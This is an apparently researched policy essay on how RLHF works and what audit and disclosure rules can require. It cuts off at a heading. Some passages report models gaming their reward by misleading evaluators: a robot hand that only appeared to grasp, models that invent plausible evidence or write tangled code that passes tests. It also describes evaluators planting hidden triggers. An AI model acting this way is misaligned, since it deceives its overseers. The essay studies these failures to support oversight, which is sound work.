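# From Known Flaws in Preference Fine-Tuning to Audit, Disclosure and Transparency Rules

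## How preference fine-tuning works and what regulators can ask for

In preference fine-tuning, a developer of an AI assistant takes a language model that can already write, collects judgments about which of its answers are better, and trains it to give more answers like those. The main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022 and most large developers have used since. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys the known flaws of RLHF and proposes standards for disclosure and auditing. Authorities in China, the European Union and the United States have written or proposed rules that apply to parts of the process. The rules they can sensibly make depend on which records, models and numbers the process produces, so this section first explains how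 it works.

### From one choice to a trained model

After its first training, on a large part of the internet, a language model does little except continue the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has had only this first training, gives George W. Bush and then goes on to an executive order, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, gives the name and the dates in office and stops. Part of that change comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a set of good answers to questions. But good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or caution no single answer is correct. People find it much easier to compare two answers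 than to write an ideal one, so RLHF uses their comparisons.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. A typical training record contains only the prompt, the two answers and a label for the preferred one, without the reason for the choice. This person may have known who held the office, or may have liked the longer and more careful reply.

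One such choice teaches a model very little, so developers collect many thousands. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. The developer then fits a reward model to them. This is usually a language model whose last layer has been swapped for one that puts out a single number, a score for how good an answer is. Training adjusts the scores until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

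P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. If the Ramaphosa answer scores one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from an older theory of human choice. In this theory, each answer has a true value, the person perceives that value plus some random noise, and they choose the answer with the higher perceived value. This is a strong assumption because it places everyone on one shared scale and treats disagreement as noise. The reward model will therefore treat a minority of evaluators who consistently want something different much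 like people who were not paying attention. Liu and colleagues describe newer reward models that allow for differences between people, though someone still has to decide whose preferences the model should serve.

The formula also uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, scores from two companies' reward models are not comparable, and a rule requiring "a reward of at least 5" would not be useful. A regulator could instead ask how often the reward model correctly predicts choices that the developer kept out of its training. That figure is meaningful, though not sufficient.

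In the last step, the developer trains the assistant itself, called the policy. The policy receives prompts and writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score normally applies to a whole answer, so it doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it.

### The penalty for moving too far

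If the policy simply chased the highest score, it would drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The training objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy writes to it, π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. For a given prompt it is

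KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

with the sum running over all possible answers. If the two models give every answer with the same probability, the divergence is zero. It grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The developer chooses β, the price of each unit of movement.

A toy calculation shows how lowering β lets the policy follow the reward model further from the starting model. Suppose only the two answers about South Africa exist, the starting model gives each half the time, and the reward model scores Ramaphosa two points higher. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so the total is 1. With β at 2, the policy names Ramaphosa 73% of the time and the divergence is 0.11. With β at 1 the figures are 88% and 0.33, and with β at 0.5 they are 98% and 0.60.

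Lambert writes of developers spending a "KL budget". A company could easily report β and the final divergence, but these numbers would be hard to interpret. KL divergence measures how much the model has changed but not in which direction, so the toy example would have produced exactly the same divergences if the evaluator had preferred Zuma. In practice it is also averaged over many prompts, so a model could change a great deal on a few sensitive questions and still have a small overall divergence.

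### Practice by 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. Fine-tuning also uses more data than it once did. InstructGPT began with roughly 10,000 demonstrations. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, began with about a million demonstrations, mostly written by other models. It was then trained on about a million preference pairs, followed by a short round of reinforcement learning on around 10,000 prompts with answers that a program could check.

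Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. The solution used in the toy example derives the best policy from the rewards, and it can be rearranged to derive the rewards from how far the policy has moved on each answer. Liu and colleagues set out the algebra. The score of an answer becomes β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) plus a term that is the same for both answers and so cancels. The developer can put this score into the preference formula and train the policy directly on the pairs. DPO uses the same data and still assumes a single shared scale, but a rule that required documentation of "the reward model" would have nothing to apply to.

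With AI feedback, a language model judges answers in place of human evaluators. The best-known version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. A model drafts answers, criticises them against a list of written principles and revises them, and the developer trains the model on the revisions. The model then produces pairs of answers, and an AI evaluator picks the one that fits the principles better. This costs far less than human labelling. It also puts the value judgments in a document that the company can publish. Publishing it helps oversight, although the principles do not determine how the AI evaluator applies them. Many systems still use some human judgments as a reference.

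For mathematics and programming, a developer can often do without preferences. A program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code, and the reward is 1 or 0. This works only where such a check exists, and it doesn't address tone, helpfulness or most of safety. Rubrics extend the approach to open-ended tasks. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), they break quality into explicit criteria, a model judges each one, and the results are combined into one score that depends heavily on that judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubrics most compelling where a task calls for partial credit, clear explanation or safety, and favors automatic checks for mathematics and code because they are cheaper and less subjective. Developers mix these methods. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, learned mostly from automatic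 checks, but its final round of training also used preference reward models.

What a regulator needs to inspect depends on the training method. For RLHF and DPO, it is the evaluators, their instructions and their choices. For AI feedback, it is the principles and the judging model, and for automatic checks, it is the checking program. A rule written only for human labellers would miss a growing share of the training. Loose wording also causes problems. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, catalogue 48 ways of adapting a trained model and point out that "fine-tuning" can mean updating all of its parameters, updating some of them, or training a small add-on.

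### The instruments

A regulator has roughly four tools. Public disclosure requires a company to publish specified information. Confidential reporting requires it to give information to an authority that keeps it private. In an audit, someone outside the team that built the system examines the company's records, technology and claims, and reports whether the claims are true or whether the company meets a standard. A performance standard sets a result that the finished model must reach, however the company trained it.

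For the question about South Africa, a disclosure duty might require the company to publish how many evaluators it used, where they live and what it told them to do about facts they could not check. A confidential report might show the regulator how often two evaluators disagreed on the same pair. An auditor might have other people judge a sample of the comparisons again. A performance standard might require the assistant to correctly answer a certain share of questions about current office-holders.

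These tools depend on one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone cannot support trust in the most capable systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. But it also concedes that verifying a company's claims has limited value if the company has claimed almost nothing. It therefore says auditors should also assess companies against relevant standards, and adds that disclosure duties can make audits more effective by giving auditors meaningful claims to check. The paper uses "transparency" only for fully public information. Others also use it for private reports to a regulator, so a company can be "transparent" in that sense while the public learns nothing.

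A performance standard still works when the training method changes, since it applies equally to a model trained on human choices and to one trained by an automatic checker. Its weakness is that it relies on a test, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer that knows the questions can correct the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

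How much these measures achieve depends on what the checker can access. Black-box access lets the checker only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets the checker inspect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and its internal activity as it runs. Process access lets the checker see how the company made the model, through the training data, the instructions to evaluators, the logs and the staff who did the work.

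Papers define "white-box access" differently, and the differences matter for anyone drafting a law. The 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues calls most of what process access covers "outside-the-box" access and separates it from white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, likewise separate access to a model from information about it. But Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, and so does *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). Under the narrower definition, an inspector with a legal right to "white-box access" could have all the model's weights and still have no right to see what the evaluators were told. An outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically starts with black-box access and needs the developer's cooperation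 to get more.

### What can go wrong

In their 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into those that better practice could fix and those that no version of RLHF would fully remove. They count careless mistakes by hurried evaluators as fixable, and models' ability to mislead evaluators into approving bad answers as a fundamental limit. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp, but it is useful for rule-making. A regulator can reasonably order a company to fix the first kind of problem, but can only ask for measurement, warnings and other safeguards for the second.

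Three failures matter most here. Evaluators make mistakes and have biases, and the model learns both. The reward captures only part of what people want, so a model trained hard on it can score better while serving them worse. The resulting safety behaviour can be shallow, so a model that refuses a harmful request in its usual form may comply when the wording or setting changes slightly.

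## The 2023 disclosure list and what makes a requirement workable

In a 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues catalogue 23 problems with RLHF and list facts that companies could disclose about them. They label 13 of the problems tractable (fixable within RLHF) and 10 fundamental.

### Duties to fix and duties to disclose

One experiment in the survey illustrates a tractable problem. Researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using judgments from people who saw only a flat picture of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Evaluators who could see everything the system could observe would not have made that mistake. But people can also approve a bad answer when they have all the relevant information, because it sounds confident or flatters them. Training rewards whatever wins approval, so the system will tend to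 learn to exploit whatever weaknesses remain in people's judgment, which is why the survey classes this problem as fundamental.

A legislature can order a company to show its evaluators the full information, and can fine it for failing to. If it ordered companies to make sure that evaluators are never misled, every company using RLHF would be in breach, and the rule would either effectively ban RLHF or go unenforced. The authors advise addressing fundamental limits by avoiding RLHF or compensating with other safety measures. Besides requiring disclosure and safeguards, a law could limit use, for example by forbidding companies to rely on human approval alone where a wrong answer could kill someone.

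The survey's division between tractable and fundamental problems is less clear than a statute would need. The survey lists vulnerability to deliberate attack as tractable because more robust training could address it, but it also reports that attempts to guarantee robustness against realistic attacks have failed in practice. A regulator who trusted that label might order companies to do something that none of them knows how to do. The "fundamental" label could mislead a regulator too. The survey applies it to the problem that one reward function cannot represent people who disagree, but adds that this is a limit of AI alignment in general, so a company would not escape it by dropping RLHF. A better legal test is probably whether a competent company could fix the problem today, and the regulator would have to reapply it every few years.

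Six of the ten problems with collecting feedback are tractable, compared with only one of the five problems with the reward model. Requiring developers to fix problems will therefore achieve most in how they hire evaluators and choose data. For the reward model, regulators will mostly have to settle for requiring measurement.

### The eleven items

The list is meant for companies that use RLHF in high-stakes or safety-critical applications. The authors propose that these companies report to the public, auditors or both. Three of the items involve red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

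| Part of the process | What the company would disclose | Risk this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | How it pretrained the model, and on what data | Biases that the assistant takes over from the starting model |
| Human feedback | How it selected and trained evaluators | Malicious, unrepresentative or incapable evaluators |
| Human feedback | How it chose the examples they judged | Unrepresentative examples, too few hostile ones, or poisoned data from public users |
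| Human feedback | What type of feedback it collected | Feedback too scarce or too crude to convey what people want |
| Human feedback | How it checked quality and consistency between evaluators | Weak quality control |
| Reward model | The loss function (the formula that training minimises) and the treatment of disagreement | A poor fit between the reward model's assumptions and real people |
| Reward model | Results of evaluation, including red teaming | A reward model that favours the wrong answers |
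| Policy | Results of evaluation, including red teaming and tests for risky abilities such as deception | An assistant that behaves badly despite its training |
| Wider safety | Internal and external audits and red teaming | Dangers that testers have already found |
| Wider safety | Expected risks and likely failures | Dangers that the company foresaw, or failed to foresee |
| Wider safety | Plans for monitoring and correction | Failures after release that nobody is ready to fix |

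The list includes pretraining because the KL penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting model, so the assistant also keeps biases from web text. For instance, if a confident tone correlates with correctness in the starting model's answers, the reward model can learn to reward confidence itself.

The choice of examples matters partly for security. An evaluator who can write any conversation could plant a hidden trigger by preferring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears. In 2023 it was unclear how feasible this was in RLHF, but a similar attack on supervised fine-tuning had worked with very few examples.

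An example from the survey shows how the type of feedback can change which answer wins. Suppose evaluators always value answers of type A at 1. They value answers of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook the merit and value them at 0. B is worth 4 on average, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% win rate gives A a score about 0.4 higher than B's, so training pushes the assistant towards the worse answers. Numerical ratings would reflect the difference, but people find them harder to give and agree less with one another when they do. A reader who knows that a company collected only pairwise choices can at least look for this error.

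For a standard reward model, the entry on disagreement would take one line stating that the company used the Bradley–Terry loss and treated disagreement as noise. The evaluation items need more work. Companies usually test a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and asking people whether they like the results. That uses human approval to check a model of human approval, so a blind spot that spoiled the training can also spoil the test. This is a good reason to insist on red teaming, where people look for faults instead of choosing the answer they prefer.

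The 2023 list leaves specific policy to others. It sets no company or model size at which a duty begins, no format, no deadline and no penalty, and it leaves open which items should be public. In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues had already proposed Reward Reports, which centre on regular reporting of what a system's reward consists of. Regular reporting is worth keeping because developers often repeat the cycle of feedback and training, so an old description of the evaluators may not fit the current model.

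### Where disclosure rules fail

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe three gaps that make such rules ineffective. They write about training data in general, but evaluators' judgments are training data too.

The specification gap is the difference between what a rule is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. Someone who wants to know whether a model learned from her personal information needs a way to search the training data, but current laws require only a general statement about whether the data include personal information. Sometimes no disclosure about data would achieve the aim. For example, a developer can give extra weight to minority views during training, so a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

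A disclosure rule has an enforcement gap when it lacks a means of ensuring that companies comply and tell the truth. Advocates often call for "nutrition labels" for AI, but Shen and colleagues point out that the United States has policed food labels poorly. When the Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI disclosures are even harder to check, because a laboratory can measure the vitamin C in juice, but nobody can work out from a chatbot's answers what its evaluators were paid. A company that admits to a doubtful source of data may also face a copyright or privacy suit that costs far more than the penalty for silence, particularly under a law like California's on training data, which names no agency to enforce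 it.

The impact gap is the gap between disclosure and better conduct. Closing it requires readers to understand the information and have an alternative to turn to, and companies to improve the product and not just the paperwork. After the United States required labels for sesame, an allergen, more products listed it, since over-reporting carried less risk than under-reporting. Companies could respond the same way to the item on expected risks by listing every failure they can imagine, which would protect them without telling readers which failures are likely.

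Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, add a test that a legislature can apply before it writes a rule. They ask whether anyone knows how to produce the information (technical feasibility) and whether the government has the staff and expertise to implement the rule (institutional feasibility). A duty to predict a system's effects on society, or to explain why it gave a particular answer, may fail on technical grounds. Even a simple duty can fail on institutional grounds. A 2020 executive order told US federal agencies, which have no competitors to worry about, to publish inventories of their own uses of AI. At best half of the agencies with known uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial scanning.

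Guha and colleagues also conclude from research in other fields that disclosure works best when people can understand it, act on it and verify it. They therefore prefer disclosures about how a system performs to disclosures about how a company built it, because researchers still have a poor understanding of how training choices affect behaviour. Their example is Galactica, which Meta trained on carefully selected scientific texts but which still produced false science.

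This objection to the 2023 list is serious, since more than half of the items describe how the company built the system. It holds for a buyer choosing between two assistants, for whom I expect test results to matter more. It is weaker for an investigator. A test can show that an assistant flatters its users, but not whether the instructions to evaluators, the examples or the reward model caused the flattery, and a company ordered to correct the fault has to find the cause. Developers can also train towards a known test. A sensible rule would require both kinds of information and send each to the people who can use it.

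### Evaluator selection as a worked example

A law that told companies to "describe how evaluators are selected and trained" would be a clear example of the specification gap. A company could comply by replying that it uses a diverse group of carefully trained people, which would reveal almost nothing.

The item covers three risks, and each calls for different facts. A company could show that its evaluators are capable by reporting what screening test they took and how many passed in each subject. It could show that they are representative by comparing their countries, languages and ages with those of its users. It could show that it guards against malicious evaluators by describing its identity checks and how it looks for suspicious patterns in the judgments.

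The disclosure should also state the criterion for selecting evaluators. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI chose evaluators for its 2022 work partly for their agreement with its researchers' judgments. This is a reasonable way to find careful people, but it excludes careful people who disagree with the researchers. It also tends to raise the agreement rate that a company then reports as proof of quality. A regulator who saw that rate without knowing the criterion could mistake uniformity for accuracy.

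The survey classes poor selection of evaluators as a tractable problem, so a law could go beyond disclosure and set a minimum standard, such as medical training for people who judge medical answers. No selection method will settle what the assistant should say when people's values conflict. On those questions, the law can only require the company to disclose whose judgments it used.

Most of the information is easy to produce because it is already in hiring files and test results. Where a contractor holds those files, the law could require the developer to obtain them. Representativeness is harder to report because a company has to ask its workers about matters such as age, ethnicity or politics, so detecting bias conflicts with protecting their privacy. Reporting only totals for large groups would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

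Checking the answers is harder than producing them, because the finished model doesn't show how the company recruited its evaluators. For claims about data workers, Shen and colleagues expect regulators to depend largely on complaints. An inspector with access to the company's records could also match the screening results to the people who made the judgments, interview some of them, and ask a sample to retake the test. Much of this is ordinary labour inspection and needs little knowledge of machine learning. Evaluator selection is therefore more institutionally feasible than most items on the list.

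It is less certain that disclosure would change how companies behave. Few people will choose a chatbot by the pass rate of its evaluators. A hospital buying an assistant might, and researchers could compare companies if all of them reported in the same form. But if every developer hires through the same few labelling firms, the hospital has no alternative to choose, and only a minimum standard would change what companies do.

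A workable requirement might oblige a company to publish the selection criteria for each of its largest groups of evaluators, the pass rate by subject, and the countries and languages of those who passed. The company would use a standard form, update it whenever it retrained the model on new judgments, and keep the individual records for an inspector.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the broadest measure of voluntary disclosure, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each one on which the company had published enough. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies averaged 41 points. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The Index covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, and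 newer models have since replaced most of them.

Several indicators concern post-training, the stage that includes preference fine-tuning, or the risks it is supposed to reduce.

| What the company published | Companies, of 13 |
|---|---|
| The risks it considered during development | 9 |
| The safety measures it added in post-training | 8 |
| The abilities it aimed to improve in post-training | 7 |
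| Which risk each safety measure addresses | 5 |
| Tests of whether the safety measures work | 3 |
| Code and prompts with which outsiders could repeat those tests | 0 |

Fewer companies disclosed information that was easier to use against them. Eight companies named their safety measures, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well the measures worked, and no outsider could rerun those tests exactly.

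Three other indicators resemble the 2023 list's items on evaluators. They cover the main sources of new human-made data, the instructions given to the people who made it, and those people's pay, location and protections. They are among 12 indicators on how companies acquire data, on which companies scored 31% on average. IBM earned all 12 points and OpenAI earned one. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned none, so they published too little on all three human-data indicators. The project has long had an indicator on wages, which *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) gives as a typical example. Some companies answered the labour questions that year by stating that they used no human labour, so a point does not always mean that a company described working conditions.

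No indicator covers how often evaluators agree or how well a reward model predicts their choices. These are two of the most informative numbers about a company's preference fine-tuning, and the company could score 100 without disclosing either.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but the latest drop overstates the decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, altered 36 and made several of them stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. Without these companies, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The indicators on the stages of training and the objective of each are better evidence of a real decline, because they had changed little and fewer companies met them than in earlier editions (about half). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the summary by the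 research centre that runs the project, also reports that only 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

Commercial incentives explain part of the pattern. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask how a supplier built its model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. If so, voluntary disclosure will stay most limited for products whose customers don't ask for it, such as consumer chatbots.

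### The case against publication

Companies have reasons besides embarrassment to withhold information. Good evaluator instructions and well-chosen examples take time and money to develop, and a competitor could copy them from a public report. Guha and colleagues note that businesses already use the US Freedom of Information Act to learn about one another. IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything and stay in business, but IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, and a frontier developer has much more to lose.

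Publication can also help attackers, because someone who knows which harmful requests a company trained its model to refuse can concentrate on the ones it missed. Social media platforms have long made this argument about their moderation systems. It is a convincing reason to withhold exact prompts but a weak one for withholding general descriptions. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index describe how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

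Disclosure can also become a formality, with companies filling in the form in vague phrases. Small firms can struggle with the cost, and the paperwork may delay updates that would have fixed real faults. Disclosure can even make conduct worse. In experiments that Guha and colleagues cite, advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest then gave more biased advice, and their clients felt less comfortable refusing it. The experiments studied individual advisers, not AI companies, so they are only suggestive evidence against the idea that disclosure is harmless at worst.

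The usual reply to worries about secrecy and misuse is that companies can give auditors sensitive details in confidence. Casper and colleagues argue that a company can often describe its safety measures without revealing anything that others could copy, and can show an auditor the rest. For evaluator selection, a company would publish the criteria and pass rates and give the auditor the test questions and personal records. For red teaming, it would publish the kinds of attack it tried and how often they succeeded, and show the auditor the prompts.

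This arrangement avoids most of the harm from publication but doesn't prevent box-ticking, since a company can also send empty paperwork to an auditor. It also relies heavily on the auditor. In 2024 Guha and colleagues found no US agency well placed to audit AI systems, and they call the independence of private auditors notoriously difficult to secure. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also objects that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure, which cannot create public trust by itself.

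A practical reason to keep at least the main claims public is that, if enforcement depends on complaints, the people who might complain have to know what the company said. An evaluator who never took a screening test could refute the company's claim that every evaluator passed one, but not if only the auditor has read it.

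## Errors and bias in evaluators' judgments

The model learns evaluators' mistakes along with their preferences. The usual check for these mistakes is inter-rater agreement, which is how often two evaluators give the same judgment on the same item. This measure does not distinguish between carelessness, work that is too hard to judge, answers that mislead the evaluator, and honest disagreement about which answer is better.

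Carelessness is the easiest source of error to reduce. In their survey, Casper and colleagues note that companies often pay evaluators per example, which rewards haste, and that knowledge workers increasingly give their work to a chatbot. Better pay and spot checks help with both problems, but they help much less when the work is hard. In a 2022 experiment that the survey cites, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors.

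Misleading answers are a separate problem because training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, so it can make such answers more common. Honest disagreement between evaluators isn't an error. Two careful, well-informed evaluators can differ over whether a medical answer should be blunt or gentle, and more instruction won't show which of them is right.

### What an agreement rate can show

In three papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2020 and 2022, the rates of agreement between pairs of evaluators, or between evaluators and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%. These figures are historical, since the models are long obsolete.

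Suppose a company reports today that two evaluators agree on 73% of pairs. Some of that is luck. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each evaluator picks the first answer half the time, two people choosing at random would agree on 50% of the pairs. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the other. Two people who each label 90% of answers "harmless" without reading them will agree 82% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

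How accurate are the evaluators who agree on 73% of pairs? Suppose every pair has one better answer, each evaluator finds it with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

which gives p = 0.84. Each evaluator is right about 84% of the time. (The equation has a second solution, 0.16, so even the claim that evaluators are mostly right is an assumption.)

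The same 73% agreement can arise when nobody makes a mistake. If everyone prefers the same answer on 46% of pairs, and tastes split evenly on the other 54%, agreement is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. It can also arise when evaluators are right much less than 84% of the time. Suppose that everyone picks a convincing wrong answer on 20% of pairs, and that each evaluator is right 78.5% of the time on the rest. Agreement is still 73%, but only 63% of the judgments are right.

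A company in the 84% case should look for more careful evaluators. A company whose evaluators have different tastes has to decide whose to follow. If the same answers mislead all the evaluators, hiring more people like them won't help. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which of these problems a company has.

The company can narrow it down further by showing evaluators an item they have already judged and by comparing their judgments with those of experts who took their time.

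| Cause | Same person, same item, later | Two people | Against expert answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often differs | Often differ | Often wrong |
| Work too hard to judge | Differs if the person is guessing | Differ if both are guessing | Often wrong |
| Misled by the answer | Usually the same | Usually agree | Wrong |
| Honest disagreement | Usually the same | Often differ | No single right answer |

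In the example, evaluators who make new random errors each time they judge would repeat their own choice only 73% of the time, while those with sincere and settled tastes would almost always repeat it.

### Evaluators misled by the model

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. The researchers trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers, who knew the right answers, hired 35 freelancers to judge the arguments and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per argument, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct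 judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

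Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After RLHF, the first model invented more plausible evidence for its wrong answers, and the second wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tried. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since the freelancers used their full three minutes before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

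The programming task also shows how much evaluators' mistakes can overlap. Their verdicts correlated with the truth at 0.49 and with one another at 0.63. If their mistakes had been independent, two evaluators' verdicts would have correlated at only about 0.24 (0.49 squared).

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs may account for much of the experiment's result. Their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reports that the training software cut passages of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) to 482, so the model usually could not have known the answer. The reward model never saw the passage. The best strategy under those conditions was to guess and argue well, and in the critics' rerun the trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

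When the critics supplied the full passages and used a newer model that reasoned step by step, accuracy rose along with the reward. Restoring the cuts in this new setup lowered accuracy but did not bring back the original pattern, in which accuracy fell as the reward rose, so the cuts alone probably don't explain the original result. The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. In programming, where the software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues reply that such cuts are common in practice, and that withholding the passage imitates evaluators who have no time to read it.

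The experiment is good evidence that hard-working people can get worse at catching errors when the reward takes little account of the facts, but weak evidence of how often this happens in a well-built system. The published paper did not mention the cut passages, and the critics found them only by reading the code. An auditor with black-box access would have had little chance of finding the cause, so a developer should have to record what its evaluators and its reward model could see.

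### Judgments that do not hold still

Honest disagreement requires each evaluator to have a view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that on many items people have none, or make one up on the spot. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, someone gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points, but there were only three pairs, and a single researcher judged them equivalent.

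In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, so their inconsistency biased the ratings instead of averaging out. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix describes a simulation with panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the more consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% figure seems to add the two together, in which case filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped about 11%.

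Even 11% would be enough to change what a model learns to refuse. The filtered labels aren't necessarily better, because a person can be consistently too strict. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

They also found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company could not screen for it when hiring. It could detect it cheaply by repeating items. They estimate that repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 job. But repeating items does not reveal when evaluators interpret a question differently from each other, because an evaluator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and a colleague who always takes it to mean "kind" will both pass.

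Working conditions might also affect judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that evaluators under sustained strain, such as from reading about abuse and self-harm, may come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, whose work differs from comparing answers. The suggestion is still a hypothesis, and the planned pilot would check only whether the proposed measures of comforting language work. Testing the main prediction, that the preference grows with exposure, requires records that outsiders don't have.

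Even a small shift in judgments could matter. Suppose strain affects 20% of judgments and makes the comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those cases. Its overall win rate then rises from 50% to 53%, and under the Bradley–Terry formula its score rises by 0.12 relative to the alternative. With the KL penalty β set at 0.1, the best policy's odds of giving the comforting answer would be about 3.3 times as high as without the strain (e^(0.12/0.1)).

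When evaluators work under the same pressure, their judgments can shift together, so checking whether they agree would not reveal the bias. Testing the reward model on judgments held back from its training would also miss it if the same people supplied them. A large workforce offers less protection than it seems to. If 1,000 evaluators work in teams of 200, and judgments within a team correlate at 0.1, together they provide about as much information as 48 independent evaluators.

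### Whose judgment evaluators are meant to give

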